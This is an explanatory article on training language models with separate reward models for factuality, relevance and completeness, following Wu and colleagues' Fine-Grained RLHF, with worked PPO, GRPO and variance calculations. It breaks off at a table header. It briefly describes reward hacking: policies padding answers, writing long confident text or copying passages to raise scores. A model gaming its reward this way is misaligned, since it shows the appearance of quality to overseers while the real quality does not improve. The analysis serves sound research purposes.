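# Separate reward models for factuality, relevance and completeness in long-form text

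## What a reward model does, and what makes a long answer good

A reward model gives a language model's answer a numeric score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual reward model returns one score for the general quality of a whole answer, called the overall reward. When an answer runs to several sentences, that score has to cover several qualities. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains three reward models, for factuality, relevance and completeness. Roughly, these are whether an answer is true, whether it keeps to the question, and whether it covers what the question asks for. A quality with its own score is called an attribute, and its score is called a component reward until the training code combines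 it with the others.

### The training loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training as a loop. The language model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer, drawing each token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to the probabilities it currently assigns. The reward model takes the prompt and the answer and returns a score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts.

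Most reward models learn from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training pushes the reward model to score the chosen answer higher. The standard formula turns the gap between two scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability:

P(a person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Because the formula uses only the gap, scores of 101 and 103 fit the data as well as scores of 1 and 3, so the absolute size of a score has no fixed meaning. Other reward models are classifiers, which learn from labels such as "error" and "no error". Some developers instead prompt an existing language model to act as the judge.

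Any of these is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy can find answers that exploit the difference. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Raising the reward without raising the quality behind it is reward hacking. The usual guard is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. In the common form, each token costs

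β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

and the training code takes this amount off the reward. If β is 0.1 and training has raised a token's probability from 25% to 50%, that token costs about 0.07. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the penalty partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also credits it with deterring the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Most RLHF systems still include it in 2026, according to Lambert, though developers often drop it when they train models for reasoning on tasks with checkable answers.

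### PPO and GRPO

A score of 6 means little unless we know what the policy usually scores on that prompt. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. The two algorithms used in most experiments on long answers differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

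Proximal policy optimization (PPO) calculates each token's advantage using a value model, a second network that estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is roughly the reward that followed the token minus that estimate. PPO also clips its updates, so once a token's probability has moved beyond a set margin in the desired direction, the same batch of answers pushes it no further. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's score arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every earlier token. Wu and colleagues used PPO with denser (more frequent) rewards, with some scores arriving at the ends of sentences and parts of sentences.

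Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no value model. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, 64 of them in that paper's own training run, and the group supplies the expectation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the basic version, every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that rewards each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end at or after it. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective, so it does not affect the advantage.

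If all the answers in a group score the same, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a small positive constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. The advantages in such a group are all zero, and its rewards contribute nothing to the update. If the scores differ slightly, the division magnifies the differences, so a group with nearly equal scores can change the policy as much as a group with a wide spread. Some later variants of GRPO omit the division for this reason.

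### Factuality, relevance and completeness

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) defines a long-form question as one that has a single, well-defined information need and requires a detailed answer of several sentences. The question "Which three gases are the most common in the Earth's atmosphere?", which Wu and colleagues also use as an illustration, is much simpler but is enough to tell the attributes apart. For dry air, the answer is nitrogen (78%), oxygen (21%) and argon (0.9%).

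Factuality is the extent to which evidence supports an answer's claims. A common measure is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. Factuality therefore depends on which evidence is chosen. Annotators for Wu and colleagues checked claims against a fixed set of passages and marked both false and unverifiable claims, so a true claim could count as an error if the passages did not support it.

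Relevance is the extent to which an answer bears on the question. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for long answers to questions about images, scores each sentence 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no relevance and averages the scores. Completeness is the extent to which the answer covers what it should. *MAVIS* measures this against a list of single facts taken from a reference answer and filtered by human annotators. Deciding what belongs on such a list is much harder for an open-ended question than for a question about three gases.

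The table applies these measures to four answers. The last column holds invented overall scores on a ten-point scale.

| Answer | Text | Factuality | Relevance | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Nitrogen comes first, oxygen second and argon third. | 3 of 3 claims | 1 | 3 of 3 gases | 8 |
| False claim | Nitrogen comes first, oxygen second and argon third, at about 9% of dry air. | 3 of 4 claims | 1 | 3 of 3 gases | 4 |
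| Irrelevant material | Nitrogen comes first, oxygen second and argon third. Argon also fills the gap in some double-glazed windows. | 4 of 4 claims | 0.5 | 3 of 3 gases | 4 |
| Omission | Nitrogen comes first and oxygen second. | 2 of 2 claims | 1 | 2 of 3 gases | 4 |

The component scores identify each fault, but the overall score is 4 for all three faulty answers, so nobody could tell from it whether an answer has a wrong figure, an irrelevant remark or a missing gas. In GRPO the group mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so the good answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each faulty answer gets −0.58. Every token in a faulty answer gets that same −0.58, including those in the correct statement "nitrogen comes first".

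The overall score is still useful, because comparing answers can show which parts were at fault, given enough samples. All four answers begin with "nitrogen comes first", so the positive and negative pushes on those words roughly cancel, while the 9% figure appears only in an answer with a negative advantage. Component rewards provide that information directly, if they are right. In practice, faults also overlap. In Wu and colleagues' version of the example, the faulty answer puts carbon dioxide third, which is false and also leaves out argon.

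Studies of how people judge long answers give some support to both approaches. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) found that experts weighed many aspects, some of which conflict, such as completeness and conciseness, and concluded that an overall score is not meaningful. That conclusion seems too strong. Jahan and colleagues scored answers on nine qualities and fitted simple linear models to human choices, using a sample of 5,074 comparisons. Those models performed comparably to leading language models used as judges, so overall preference has a regular structure that a single number can partly capture.

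In that structure, coherence and completeness predicted people's choices most strongly and factuality only moderately, so a reward model trained on such choices would probably undervalue factuality too. Relevance had a negative weight, perhaps because both candidate answers were usually about equally relevant. Xian, Fan and Zhang (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* that an answer's length and style can skew automatic scores, and that finer-grained evaluation reduced the problem for only some metrics.

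Relevance and completeness can conflict, a difficulty that appears with separate scores but is hidden in an overall score. Wu and colleagues write that the two can be "adversarial objectives". In search engine evaluation, precision is the share of the results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that the search found. Relevance resembles precision because it is measured against the answer's own content, while completeness resembles recall because it is measured against a list of what the answer should contain. An extra sentence cannot lower completeness and may raise it, but it lowers relevance if it is off the point. Training for completeness alone therefore favors padding, and training for relevance alone favors stopping early.

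Relevance and completeness conflict when the policy cannot reliably pick out the material that belongs, though the good answer in the table gets full marks on both. Of the three attributes, only completeness penalizes omissions. Relevance and factual precision are both measured as fractions of the answer's own content, so the answer that omits argon scores perfectly on both.

### Accuracy, score level and reward variance

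A reward model for any attribute has an accuracy, a score level and a reward variance, and a good value for one doesn't guarantee good values for the others. Accuracy is the share of labels or pairwise rankings on which the model agrees with a reference judgment. Score level is the average score it gives the policy's answers. Reward variance is how widely its scores spread over the answers the policy is likely to give to one prompt, measured as the average squared distance from the mean score.

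Suppose the policy is equally likely to write each of the four answers about gases, and the reference judgment ranks the good answer above each faulty one. This gives three pairs to rank, and a tie counts as a miss.

| Reward model | Good | False claim | Irrelevant material | Omission | Accuracy | Level | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Shifted | 18 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 3 of 3 | 15 | 3 |
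| Compressed | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3 of 3 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Misranking | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 of 3 | 5 | 3 |

The misranking model matches the original in level and variance, but it would train the policy to state the false figure. Measuring accuracy exposes this error. Reward models of overall preferences are often only modestly accurate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports 72.4% accuracy on the preferences of labelers whose comparisons had trained the reward models, and 69.6% on those of other labelers. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

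The average level of a reward model's scores is largely a matter of convention, because adding a constant to every score leaves the comparison formula unchanged. The InstructGPT paper therefore shifted its reward model so that human-written answers averaged 0. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the original and shifted models produce identical advantages, and PPO's value model can learn a constant shift as part of its estimate. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found PPO quite robust to reward models with very different output ranges. A policy that averages 0.5 on relevance and 0.1 on completeness therefore isn't necessarily better at relevance. A shift does matter when a reward arrives after every sentence, because an answer with more sentences receives the added constant more often.

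Variance depends on the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. The compressed model still ranks every pair correctly, but its gaps are a tenth the size of the original's and its variance is a hundredth. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo this rescaling. Without the division, the updates from the reward would shrink to a tenth, and an unchanged KL penalty would be ten times as strong relative to them. Because rescaling alone has this effect, Razin, Wang and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variance in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). They also proved that low variance slows training no matter how accurate the reward model is.

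Variance also depends on the policy. If a policy names all three gases every time, a completeness score has no variance on that question and provides no training signal. The same score could clearly separate the answers of a weaker policy.

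## How the first system built and scaled its three reward models

Wu and colleagues introduced training on separate scores for factuality, relevance and completeness in a 2023 paper, which called the method Fine-Grained RLHF. The paper cites 2022 work by Glaese and colleagues, who had already trained separate reward models for different attributes of dialogue but merged the scores into one. Fine-Grained RLHF instead scores relevance after each part of a sentence, factuality after each sentence, and completeness once at the end of the answer.

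The paper gives the relevance and completeness rewards the same weight, 0.3, but with the published settings, the relevance reward has about seven times the variance of the completeness reward in a typical answer. This is because the size of a reward also depends on how the annotators divided up the errors, how often it is given, and how the code rescales it.

### The questions and the starting policy

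The dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, is built on ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions with human-written answers. One question is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Arthur Meighen replaced Robert Borden that year, so a good answer names both and gives their dates in office. The human-written answers average about 65 words, which is short for long-form text.

ASQA also supplies snippets of Wikipedia that support the answers. Wu and colleagues used BM25, a standard search method that matches texts by the words they share, to find the passage closest to each snippet. They put those passages in the prompt with the question. This makes the task reading comprehension, so the policy doesn't need to recall facts and can often answer by copying.

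The dataset has 3,853 training questions, 500 development questions and 948 test questions. The starting policy was T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters and is tiny by 2026 standards. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 1,000 of the training questions with their human-written answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote one answer to each of the remaining 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions, and annotators marked the errors in those answers.

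The reward models were trained on the mistakes of one small model, T5-large. Wu and colleagues declined to score ChatGPT's answers with them, because reward models trained on T5-large's output might not generalize. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) later used the released reward models to train a policy based on LLaMA-7B, roughly nine times the size of T5-large, and *Bone Soups* (2025) used the released QA-FEEDBACK data to study trade-offs between the three attributes.

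### What the annotators marked

Wu and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and selected 15 workers after reviewing about 70 submissions to a qualification test. For each question, a worker saw the passages, the human-written reference answer and the policy's answer, and highlighted every faulty stretch of text (a span), keeping each span as short as possible.

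A span could be irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages, or unverifiable from them. Wu and colleagues merged these five labels into two categories, according to whether a worker needs the passages to spot the error. Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence became one category, which the paper calls relevance for short, and inconsistent and unverifiable facts became factuality. The relevance model therefore also detects repetition. Incoherence matters little because it made up only about 1% of the errors.

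Workers could give each span only one label, and they were instructed to ignore any factual error in an irrelevant span. This saved them from looking up claims that didn't belong in the response, but it also means that the labels undercount factual errors. Of the marked spans, 76% were labeled as relevance errors and 24% as factual errors, and some of the 76% were presumably false as well.

Workers judged completeness for the whole answer. They marked each passage sentence containing information the answer should have included, and classed the missing information as part of the answer itself, major background or minor background. They found something missing in 75% of the answers. Of the marked sentences, 31% contained a missing answer, 42% major background and 27% minor background. Finally, workers rewrote the policy's answers to fix every marked error. These corrected versions later supplied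 the training data for the completeness model.

The instructions also called for a direct answer whenever the passages contained one, but for background only if it appeared in both the passages and the reference answer. A sentence about Borden's leadership in the First World War could therefore count as relevant or irrelevant depending on whether the reference answer happened to include that background.

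To measure agreement, Wu and colleagues had two workers annotate the same 300 examples. The workers seldom marked exactly the same span boundaries. They agreed much more often on larger units: 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, 92% of sentences for factuality, and 85% of answers for completeness. The three rewards have different densities because Wu and colleagues chose units on which people could agree.

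These are raw percentages, so they include some agreement that would occur by chance. If two people each called 75% of answers incomplete at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time, so 85% is less impressive than it looks. For relevance, where errors and non-errors were about equally common, chance agreement would be close to 50%. Wu and colleagues also report lower agreement on overall preferences than on any of the three attributes, but give no figure for preferences.

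Marking errors in the answer to one question took about six minutes and cost $1.65 on average, or roughly $5,500 for one pass over all 3,353 questions. Collecting overall preferences took the same time and money per question, though workers compared four answers instead of examining one. Writing a reference answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

### The three reward models

All three reward models are versions of Longformer-base, a small language model designed for long inputs. It is an encoder, so it processes finished text rather than generating it. The reward models therefore score each answer after the policy has completed it, and the training code assigns the scores to the right positions in the text.

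| | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | Sub-sentence | Sentence | Whole answer |
| Input besides the answer | Question | Question and passages | Question and passages |
| Training data | 7,379 "has error", 8,059 "no error" | 1,600 "has error", 3,411 "no error" | 6,821 ranked pairs |
| Loss | Classification | Classification | Pairwise comparison |
| Output | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | Any number |
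| Human agreement | 83% | 92% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 77.8% | 70.9% |

For relevance, software splits the answer into sentences and then splits those at every comma and semicolon. A separator marker goes before each sub-sentence, and the model classifies the marker as "has error" or "no error" to label the sub-sentence after it. The correct label is "has error" if the sub-sentence overlaps any span that annotators marked as a relevance error. Before labeling, Wu and colleagues discarded marked spans of fewer than five words, which they judged to be mostly trivial or the work of overly strict annotators.

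Splitting at commas makes the number of relevance rewards depend on punctuation. "Nitrogen comes first, oxygen second and argon third" has two sub-sentences and can receive two relevance rewards. If "and" replaces the comma, the same content can receive only one.

The factuality model works in the same way on whole sentences, with the passages added to its input. Under the labeling rule, annotators did not check the facts in irrelevant spans, so a sentence with a relevance error and no marked factual error might still be false. Labeling it "no error" could train the model on a wrong label, so Wu and colleagues left such sentences out of the loss. But during policy training the factuality model scores every sentence, including irrelevant ones, and its scores for those are largely extrapolation.

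The completeness model returns one number for the whole answer and learns from ranked pairs, using the comparison formula from the previous section. People did not rank these pairs directly. Wu and colleagues generated the rankings in four steps:

1. Match each sub-sentence of the worker's corrected answer to the passage sentence with the greatest word overlap. Call the resulting set of passage sentences S.
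2. Sample four new answers from the starting policy and match each of them to passage sentences in the same way, giving a set S′ for each answer.
3. Score each answer by the share of S that it covers, |S′ ∩ S| / |S|.
4. Pair the answers, rank each pair by this score and drop the ties.

If S holds four passage sentences and an answer draws on three, it scores 0.75. In a manual check of 50 matches, over 90% were correct, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign that the policy often copied from the passages. Four answers per question make six pairs, so 2,853 questions could have yielded about 17,000 pairs. Only 6,821 remained, which suggests that roughly 60% were ties. The measure is coarse, and *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* points out that copying the passages is a shortcut to satisfying both factuality and completeness.

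### How accurate they were

The factuality model has the highest accuracy, 77.8%, but also the highest baseline. About 68% of its training sentences had no error, so a model that always answered "no error" would score about 68% on a similar mix. The same strategy would score about 52% for relevance, and random guessing would score 50% for completeness. The factuality model beat its baseline by about 10 points, the relevance model by about 17 and the completeness model by about 21.

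For the two classifiers, Wu and colleagues also report an F1 score on the "has error" class, which combines the share of flagged segments that really had errors with the share of errors that the model flagged. The relevance model scored 68.5 and the factuality model 67.5, so they were about equally good at finding errors. All these figures may be slightly too high, because Wu and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep based on its performance on the development questions.

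The two classifiers' accuracy was about 14 points below the rate at which two annotators agreed, so there was room to improve. The InstructGPT reward models, by contrast, had nearly reached the rate of human agreement. Completeness can't be compared this way because the annotators judged whether an answer was complete, while the model ranked pairs. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model for overall preferences on 14,981 pairs, but its accuracy was only 57.2%. They take this as evidence that overall quality is harder to judge than a specific kind of error.

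Wu and colleagues inspected a sample of 20 wrong verdicts from the relevance model. All 20 concerned background information, and the model rarely flagged a direct answer by mistake. They had left the passages out of its input because they thought relevance errors could be detected without them. But under their own instructions, background counted as relevant only if it appeared in both the passages and the reference. The model was given neither, so some of its errors were probably unavoidable.

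The factuality model mostly went wrong on sentences that rephrased the passages instead of copying them. This could push the policy toward copying if the mistakes tend to be false alarms, but the paper doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors. The model did better on direct answers, which contained over 80% of the factual errors that people marked. It caught more than 80% of the errors in those answers.

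### The reward for each token

PPO needs a reward for every token. Wu and colleagues add up the outputs of the three models and subtract the KL penalty:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_jk) × w_k × R_k(x, y, j) − β × log( P(a_t | s_t) / P_init(a_t | s_t) )

The symbols are as follows.

- r_t is the reward for the token at position t.
- k runs over the three reward models, and j over the segments that model k scores: sub-sentences, sentences, or the single whole answer.
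- T_jk is the position of the last token in segment j for model k. The term 1(t = T_jk) equals 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so each score lands on the last token of its segment.
- w_k is the weight of model k: 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.
- R_k(x, y, j) is the score that model k gives segment j, where x is the prompt and y is the complete answer.
- The last term is the KL penalty from the previous section, with β set to 0.3. P is the current policy, P_init the starting policy, a_t the token and s_t everything before it.

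The paper illustrates how the rewards combine with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The policy's first sentence wrongly states that it takes longer, and the second correctly explains that the boiling point is lower. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, so its last token receives −0.2. The second gets +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality, and the whole answer gets +0.3 for completeness, so the final token receives +1.1. All other tokens receive only the KL penalty. These rewards total +0.9 even though the direct answer is false, but the false sentence still receives a negative reward.

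PPO then converts these rewards into advantages. For each token, it adds up the value model's later prediction errors, which are the differences between what the model predicted and what happened. The setting λ determines how quickly an error's weight shrinks with distance. Wu and colleagues used 0.95, so an error 20 tokens later counts for 36% and one 50 tokens later for about 8%. The completeness reward at the end of a 100-token answer therefore has almost no direct effect on the opening words, which can get credit for completeness only through the value model's estimates at the tokens in between. For the baseline with one overall score, the best setting in their search was 0.99, which keeps 61% of an error 50 tokens away. The higher setting makes sense because this baseline's only reward comes at the end of the answer.

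Wu and colleagues fixed the weight for factuality at 0.5 and tried weights between 0 and 0.5 for relevance and completeness. They chose 0.3 for both because all three rewards rose during training with those weights.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists the settings for its experiments, which follow those of Wu and colleagues. The relevance reward is +0.3 or −0.3 for each sub-sentence, and the factuality reward is +0.5 or −0.5 for each sentence. The completeness score has no natural scale, so the code standardizes it by subtracting a mean of −0.4468 and dividing by a standard deviation of 8.3012, then multiplies the result by 0.3.

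According to the code repository, Allen Institute for AI's *Fine-Grained RLHF*, those two constants are the mean and standard deviation of the reward model's scores on its training data. Users copy them into a settings file before policy training begins, and they stay fixed as the policy changes.

A difference of 0.3 in completeness reward between two answers to the same question therefore requires a difference of 8.3 raw points. Under the comparison formula, a gap of that size means the reward model assigns a probability of more than 99.9% to the higher-scoring answer being more complete. Changing one sub-sentence from irrelevant to relevant raises the total reward by 0.6, and changing one sentence from false to true raises it by 1.0. A completeness gap must therefore exceed three standard deviations to outweigh a single factual error.

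The following illustrative calculation compares the three rewards over an answer with 4 sentences and 7 sub-sentences. It uses the "no error" rates that Wu and colleagues report for their trained policy on the test questions, which are 0.816 for factuality and 0.513 for relevance. It assumes that the segments are independent and that completeness has the same mean and spread as in the reward model's training data.

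A reward of +w with probability p and −w otherwise has an average of w(2p − 1) and a variance of 4w²p(1 − p). If segments are independent, their averages and variances add. The variance is 4 × 0.25 × 0.816 × 0.184 = 0.15 per sentence for factuality, 4 × 0.09 × 0.513 × 0.487 = 0.09 per sub-sentence for relevance, and 0.3² = 0.09 for the whole answer for completeness.

| Component | Reward | Times per answer | Average total | Variance | Share of variance |
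|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | ±0.5 | 4 | +1.26 | 0.60 | 45% |
| Relevance | ±0.3 | 7 | +0.05 | 0.63 | 48% |
| Completeness | 0.3 × standardized score | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 7% |

One relevance reward and one completeness reward have the same variance, but the relevance reward is given seven times. Factuality has slightly less variance than relevance despite having the largest weight, because its reward is given less often and most sentences get the same verdict. Completeness would need a weight of about 0.8 to match relevance here, well above 0.5, the highest value that Wu and colleagues searched. At 0.5, it would supply only 17% of the total variance.

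The exact shares depend on the assumptions. A shorter answer of 3 sentences and 5 sub-sentences would raise the share of completeness to about 9%. Errors also tend to cluster, since an answer that goes off topic may stay off topic. Clustering would increase the variance of the two denser rewards and reduce the share of completeness. The calculation also pools many questions, so some of the spread in all three rewards comes from some questions being harder than others, while training depends on how much the answers to one question differ. If the completeness scores for a single question spread only half as widely as the constants imply, and the spread of the other two rewards stayed the same, completeness would supply about 2%.

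Given this arithmetic, the weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 do not represent the relative importance of the three attributes. This does not prove that the weights were wrong. Variance indicates how much a reward can separate one answer from another, but a noisy classifier also produces variance, and a developer may want completeness to count for less.

### The bonus for an extra sentence

The average reward for an extra sentence also matters, because the policy controls the length of its answer. At a "no error" rate of 81.6%, an extra sentence adds an average of 0.5 × (0.816 − 0.184) = +0.32 from factuality. At the starting policy's rate of 74.9%, it would add +0.25. Relevance adds almost nothing on average, since its positive and negative rewards nearly cancel. The policy can therefore raise its reward by writing another sentence of ordinary quality, whether or not the answer needs one.

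A relevance penalty doesn't always cancel the factuality bonus. An irrelevant sentence with no commas loses only 0.3, because it gets a single relevance reward. If it is also true, it gains 0.5, for a net reward of 0.2. A true but irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences loses 0.6, for a net reward of -0.1. The factuality model also had the least training on irrelevant sentences.

The bonus comes from using +1 and −1 as outputs. Subtracting 0.32 from every factuality reward would give the average sentence a reward of zero and leave the variance at any fixed length unchanged. Without that correction, if the number of sentences has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, the factuality bonus adds about 0.10 to the variance, slightly more than the whole completeness reward adds.

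The KL penalty discourages longer answers because it applies to every token. With β at 0.3, a 25-token sentence loses the full 0.32 if the log ratio in the formula averages about 0.04, which means each token's probability has risen by roughly 4%. The penalty would be smaller early in training, when the policy is still close to its starting point.

### What reward whitening changes

Chen and colleagues also list a setting called reward whitening as switched on. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) traces the operation to the code for the 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. For each batch, the code calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of all the token rewards, then replaces each reward r with

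(r − m) / s + m

This is the same as multiplying every reward by 1/s and adding a constant, m(1 − 1/s), to every token.

Jiacheng Liu (2023), who had supplied Wu and colleagues with their PPO code, argues in *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* that the step is unnecessary. Liu reasons that the value model can learn the rescaled rewards, and that PPO usually normalizes the advantages afterward, which cancels the factor 1/s. The added constant is harder to dismiss because every token receives it, so its total depends on the length of the answer. Liu acknowledges that the value model would have to predict roughly how many tokens remain.

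In the worked example, that constant offsets much of the bonus for length. With a 100-token answer, 25 tokens per sentence and no KL penalty, the mean token reward is about 0.013 and the standard deviation about 0.13. Whitening multiplies every reward by about 7.6, which turns ±0.5 into ±3.8, and then subtracts about 0.09 from every token. An average sentence still adds about 0.33 in total, but the reward for a true sentence and the penalty for a false one are now 7.6 times as large, so the bonus for length is only about an eighth as large relative to them. A true but irrelevant sentence of 25 tokens and no commas now loses about 0.7 instead of gaining 0.2, though one of 15 tokens still gains slightly.

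The code whitens the rewards after adding them together, so it multiplies factuality, relevance, completeness and the KL penalty by the same number and leaves their balance unchanged. For answers of a given length, completeness still accounts for 7% of the variance from the three reward models. Changing that share would require different weights or normalizing each reward separately before adding them.

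## What training with separate rewards changed, compared with one overall score

Wu and colleagues split the reward for three reasons: people should be able to judge a narrow question more reliably than overall quality, a local reward shows which part of an answer is at fault, and adjustable weights let a developer choose what kind of answers the policy writes. Their experiments support the second reason most strongly. On long answers, a policy trained on three component rewards wrote more complete answers than one trained on an overall reward. People also preferred its answers overall, but the margin was small enough to be due to chance.

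### Whether narrow questions are easier to judge

The completeness model ranked 70.9% of its pairs correctly and the overall preference model 57.2%. Both models have the same design and 50% baseline, but the two sets of rankings came from different sources, so the gap doesn't show that completeness is easier to judge.

People ranked the preference pairs directly, whereas the word-matching rule from the previous section ranked the completeness pairs. People don't always rank the same pair the same way, which limits how accurate a reward model can appear, as it did for InstructGPT. The completeness model doesn't have this limit because it only has to reproduce the rule, which always ranks a given pair the same way.

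The preference pairs were probably also harder. After Wu and colleagues dropped ties, about 88% of the preference pairs remained, but only 40% of the completeness pairs did. The completeness model therefore never had to rank two answers that covered the same number of needed sentences, while the preference set probably kept many pairs of answers that were close in quality. The preference model had more than twice as many training pairs, so a lack of data doesn't explain its low accuracy.

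A fairer test would have people rank the same pairs of answers twice, once for completeness and once for overall quality, and train identical models on the two sets of rankings. The workers agreed more on each attribute than on overall preferences, which is more direct evidence for the claim, though judging one answer is also a different task from comparing two.

### Rewards after each sentence

Wu and colleagues tested local rewards on a task with a single attribute, toxicity, so that the two reward schemes differed only in how often they gave a reward. They trained GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 web sentences that tend to elicit toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, a Google service that scores text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic).

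One version of the policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The other received a reward after every sentence:

reward for sentence j = toxicity of sentences 1 to j − 1, minus toxicity of sentences 1 to j

Suppose the toxicity score starts at 0 and is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, so the second sentence gets the largest penalty. They add up to −0.5, while the single reward would be +0.5. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the two totals differ only by a constant. Both schemes therefore rank any two continuations in the same order and by the same margin, and the only change is where in the text the reward is given.

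| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Training with the single reward reduced toxicity by 32%, while training with the sentence rewards reduced it by 58%. Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps with the sentence rewards. The toxicity figure is the highest score among four continuations of each test prompt, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how badly another model, here the larger GPT-2 XL, predicts the text, and a lower value suggests more fluent writing. All figures are averages over three training runs.

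Wu and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for each version, choosing a KL weight of 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. In their search, a lower KL weight gave lower toxicity but higher perplexity, so the lower weight may explain part of the difference in toxicity. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the policy trained with sentence rewards also had lower perplexity.

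This is good evidence that denser rewards can help, but only on a narrow task. Continuations were limited to 48 tokens, a few sentences at most. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, and no people rated the results.

### Results on long answers

The experiment on QA-FEEDBACK compares four versions of T5-large. The starting policy was trained on 1,000 human-written answers, and a fully supervised model was trained on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. The other two were trained from the starting policy with PPO, one using the overall reward and the other using the three component rewards.

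| Model | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Fully supervised | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Overall reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Component rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

Relevance is the share of sub-sentences that the relevance model classified as "no error", and factuality is the share of sentences that the factuality model classified that way. Completeness is the average output of the completeness model. ROUGE measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of the human-written answer.

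Training with separate rewards gave the best factuality and completeness scores. The overall reward produced about half as much improvement over the starting policy in factuality and about 80% as much in completeness. These gains are large for a reward model with 57.2% accuracy, and they suggest that even a weak signal can train a policy usefully when it is repeated over many answers.

Relevance did not improve. Component rewards left it at the starting policy's 0.513, and the overall reward lowered it to 0.482.

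The scores in the first three columns favor the policy with component rewards because they come from the same reward models that trained it. Training pushed that policy to raise these scores even where the reward models were wrong. ROUGE is independent of the reward models, and the two reward-trained policies differ on it by only 0.09 points. But ROUGE is a weak check on quality. ChatGPT scored just 40.92 in the same test, although Wu and colleagues found its answers mostly concise and factual. Much of its shortfall came from omitting background that the human-written answers include.

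The workers who had annotated the training data marked errors in four models' answers to 200 random test questions. The policy trained with separate rewards made the fewest factual errors, though training with one overall reward also greatly reduced them. The policy trained with the overall reward made more relevance errors than the starting policy. The policy trained with separate rewards made fewer than both, but Wu and colleagues describe this as little or no improvement over the starting policy.

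The workers also compared pairs of answers, one from the policy trained with separate rewards and one from the policy trained with the overall reward. On completeness, the policy with separate rewards won 19.5% of comparisons, lost 9.5% and tied 71%. On overall quality, it won 30.5%, lost 24.5% and tied 45%.

A sign test shows how easily chance could produce such results. It ignores ties and treats each remaining comparison as a coin toss, which is what we would expect if the two policies were equally good. The gap between wins and losses would then have a standard deviation equal to the square root of their total, so

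z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

On completeness, 39 wins and 19 losses give a z-score of 20 / √58 = 2.63. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1% of the time. On overall quality, 61 wins and 49 losses give a z-score of 12 / √110 = 1.14, and chance would produce a gap that large at least a quarter of the time.

| Component rewards compared with | Judged on | Wins | Ties | Losses | z |
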